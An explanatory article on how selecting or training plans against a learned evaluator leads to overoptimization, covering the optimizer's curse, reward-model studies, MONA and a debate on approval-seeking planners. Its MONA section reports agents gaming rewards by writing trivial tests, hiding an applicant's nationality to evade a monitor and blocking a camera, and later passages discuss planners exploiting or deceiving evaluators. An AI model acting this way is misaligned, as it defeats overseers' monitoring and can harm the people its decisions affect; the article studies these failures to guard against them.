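where V is the plan's true value to the user and ε is the evaluator's error. Assume that V and ε are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The variance of S is then 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any score is value:

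E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)) = s/2.

The chosen plan scores 3.5 but is worth only about 1.8.

| Plans to choose from | Average top score | Average value of the chosen plan | Average value of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Choosing from more plans still helps, because the value of the chosen plan keeps rising, but the evaluator also overrates that plan by more. Decision theorists call this overrating the optimizer's curse. In this example, halving every score makes the scores right on average. That correction works for any number of plans, provided that they come from the same source as the plans used to work it out.

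The gain also depends on large errors being very rare. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x for every x above 1, the largest of 100 errors exceeds 100 in 63% of cases. A plan's true value is hardly ever above 3, so the plan with the largest error is almost always chosen, whatever its value. The chosen plan is worth about 0.02 on average, so nearly all of the gain is lost, and adding more plans lowers that average further.

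Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, a model trained on it can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even under the usual penalty for straying from its original behaviour. They did not observe this problem, as the reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

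### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection by a learned score can go before it does harm. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement of written answers, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. The smaller models then chose among n answers, and the large model scored their choices.

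Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when selection leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and grows as the chosen answers become less typical. For the best of n, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √KL, the true quality of the chosen answer closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial benefit of selection and β determines how fast the benefit is lost. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Generating more than that would produce worse answers with higher scores.

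The previous table shows that independent normal errors can't cause such a fall, so these reward models must have had errors of another kind. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. They found that the gain grows roughly in line with

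√min(K, log M),

where K is the limit on KL and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, stronger selection no longer helps. Raising M from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 15%. This too was a study of written answers.

For agents, choosing among a few finished runs often works well. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a verifier with 4 billion parameters chose among several attempts at each task. Success on a benchmark of command-line tasks reached 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a verifier that chose among ten finished runs raised success from 22.9% to 45.5%. However, both verifiers had access to the results of the runs.

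Two tests of selection before execution found the decline that Gao and colleagues described. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a learned verifier that chose among computer programs without running them. The quality of its choices peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, not much above the 0.079 for a single program. With a checker that ran the programs, quality kept rising, to 0.831. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a critic chose among single robot actions. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen action's predicted advantage rose, but the robot's success rate collapsed.

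### Search against an evaluator of short plans

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports the experiment closest to plan evaluation. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. At each step, the planner generated 256 variations on the next 20 movements, based on a policy that imitated successful demonstrations. A reward model scored these plans. The planner combined them into one plan, giving more weight to those with higher scores, then made that plan's first movement and planned again.

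One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips to train the reward model, which agreed with 97% of the labels held back for testing. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search, where the scores had little influence, but failed in all 20 with hard search, where nearly all the weight went to the top-scoring plan. The imitating policy alone succeeded every time. Hard search also succeeded every time when it used the true reward, so the fault was in the reward model.

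High accuracy on the test labels did not reveal the problem, because those labels came from a different mix of behaviour. Another reward model, trained on 500 synthetic labels, ranked about 88% of its test pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true value of the planner's own proposals. The human labels also lacked information the planner needed. The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, but a planner has to rank such pairs when all its options are similar.

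Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how wrong a selection can be. Let σ be the spread of the evaluator's errors across the candidates. If the planner takes the single best of N, the real gain can differ from the predicted gain by at most

σ√(N − 1).

The multiplier rises from 1.7 with 4 candidates to 16 with 256, but the predicted gain grows much more slowly. For normally distributed scores, the best of 4 averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean and the best of 256 about 2.8. Guaranteeing any improvement in a typical case therefore requires σ to be below about 0.6 standard deviations of the scores with 4 candidates and below 0.18 with 256. These limits assume the worst case, and hard search did help on another task.

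Labelling the planner's own behaviour was the best remedy. When half of the 500 synthetic labels were for runs the planner had produced, the arm opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs under hard search, compared with 11 of 20 before.

Another remedy was to have someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals and to limit the search according to how often the reward model agreed. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs, the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. A different person, who didn't share the reward model's weaknesses, could expose them more easily. With that person's rankings, the planner barely searched, so the arm succeeded in all 10 runs.

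### A veto, a choice and a training signal

The same evaluator can be safe in one role and dangerous in another, because the way a system uses the scores affects how strongly it favours plans that the evaluator overrates. KL divergence gives a rough way to compare this effect across roles. If a veto approves a fraction a of the planner's plans, the KL divergence of the approved plans from all the planner's plans is log(1/a).

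| Use of the score | Example | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Reject the worst 10% of plans | 0.11 |
| Choice among a few | Take the best of 4 | 0.64 |
| Choice among many | Take the best of 100 | 3.6 |
| Training | Change the planner until its plans score higher | No fixed limit |

A veto puts little optimization pressure on the evaluator as long as most plans pass. If the evaluator rejects 90% of plans and the planner keeps trying until one passes, the KL divergence of accepted plans from the planner's original distribution rises to 2.3 nats, and the planner is in effect searching for plans the evaluator will accept. A planner that also reads the reasons for each rejection can revise its next plan to address them. That helps when the reasons are right, but it also helps bad plans pass.

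Training the planner on the evaluator's scores puts the most pressure on the evaluator, because the planner can learn to write plans it would never have produced before, and training reinforces whichever plans score well. Choosing among 100 plans only selects from what the planner would have written anyway.

### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train a planner that removes some of this danger. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action for the total reward that follows:

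rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + ... + r_T.

An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get, even if nobody would approve of how it did so. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) rewards each action only with

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent still learns to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

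Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, with the same rewards for each step. The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests, then code that passes only those | Write more useful tests and better code |
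| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decide without the nationality |
| Push one block into a hole in front of a camera | Block the camera with one block and collect the reward twice | Push in one block |

In the programming task, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. In the loan task, the data rewarded discrimination because the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent evaded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, that agent's accuracy fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

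The trade-off was that the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent, because its loan decisions were roughly as good as they could be without using the applicant's nationality. More generally, an agent trained this way won't learn an excellent strategy that its overseer wouldn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. They don't think current systems need MONA.

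The method also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, so the programming agent could still write code that simply returns the expected answer to each test. This matters for plan evaluation because a forty-step plan that an evaluator approves as a whole counts as one large step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which rules out approving plans too complex for the overseer to follow.

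The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, the overseer estimated an action's value by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring the result. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries. This requirement is a problem for plan evaluators, which need outcomes to learn which plans work. Outcomes from earlier, unrelated plans may be safe to use. But if a developer keeps retraining the evaluator on the results of the same planner's plans and rewards the planner with the new scores, the planner could again have an incentive to mislead the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

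### Should a planner aim for approval?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building any agent whose goal is a high evaluation of its plans. He wrote that such an agent is aligned to the evaluations rather than to what they are meant to measure. He compared a child who wants to do what his mother would rate as working hard with one who wants to work hard. At first they behave alike, but as they get smarter, the first child notices what distorts his mother's ratings. For example, if she has a crush on the gym teacher, she may overrate plans that involve spending time near him, which gives the child a reason to choose those plans.

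The second child can also make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he has no wish to find errors in his own judgement. Turner thought a smarter evaluator would not solve the problem, because the planner would shape its plans to exploit that evaluator. He also applied the argument to Christiano's approval-directed agents, though he expected little trouble if they could choose from only a small set of actions.

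Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that the risk is real but asked what the alternative was. Somebody has to instil the second child's values, and that can go wrong too. The child might come to value difficult work, enrol in ever harder courses and get ever worse grades. Similarly, an agent meant to value diamonds could come to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once mistook a picture for the real thing, and it would then pursue pictures with all its ability. Shah thought the two approaches had to be compared, and that showing one can fail was not enough.

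Turner replied that instilled values can be imperfect and still work because the agent isn't searching for cases where they fail, whereas an evaluator facing a very wide search has to be right about every plan. Shah answered that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the planner can't find its errors, and that it could inspect the planner's reasoning and training as well as the finished plan. They did not settle the disagreement.

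Turner's objection is much weaker against an evaluator that serves only as a gate. Suppose a planner's goal is to free disk space, and it submits its plan only because the system requires it. It may hit one of the evaluator's errors by chance, but it isn't searching for them, because scoring well isn't its goal. The objection is strong again if the planner learns from the verdicts, which can happen unintentionally. For example, a developer might train the next version of the planner on plans that passed the check. That version will learn to write plans this evaluator approves, including those it approves by mistake.

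Shah's point fully applies to a gate. If training gave the planner a slightly wrong goal, such as freeing space regardless of what is deleted, it will propose bad deletions without trying to deceive anyone. The gate is meant to stop those plans, but it can do so only where its errors differ from the planner's. A planner with its own aims might also deliberately deceive the evaluator, and the evaluator's success at catching honest mistakes would be weak evidence that it could handle deception.

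A developer can watch for the problem by having a second evaluator, preferably from another model family, judge a random sample of the plans that the first one approves. The second evaluator's verdicts are not used to block or rank plans or to train any model. If it rejects a growing share of the sample while the first evaluator's approval rate holds steady or rises, the planner has probably learned the first evaluator's weaknesses. People would then need to review the disputed plans, because the second evaluator can also be wrong.
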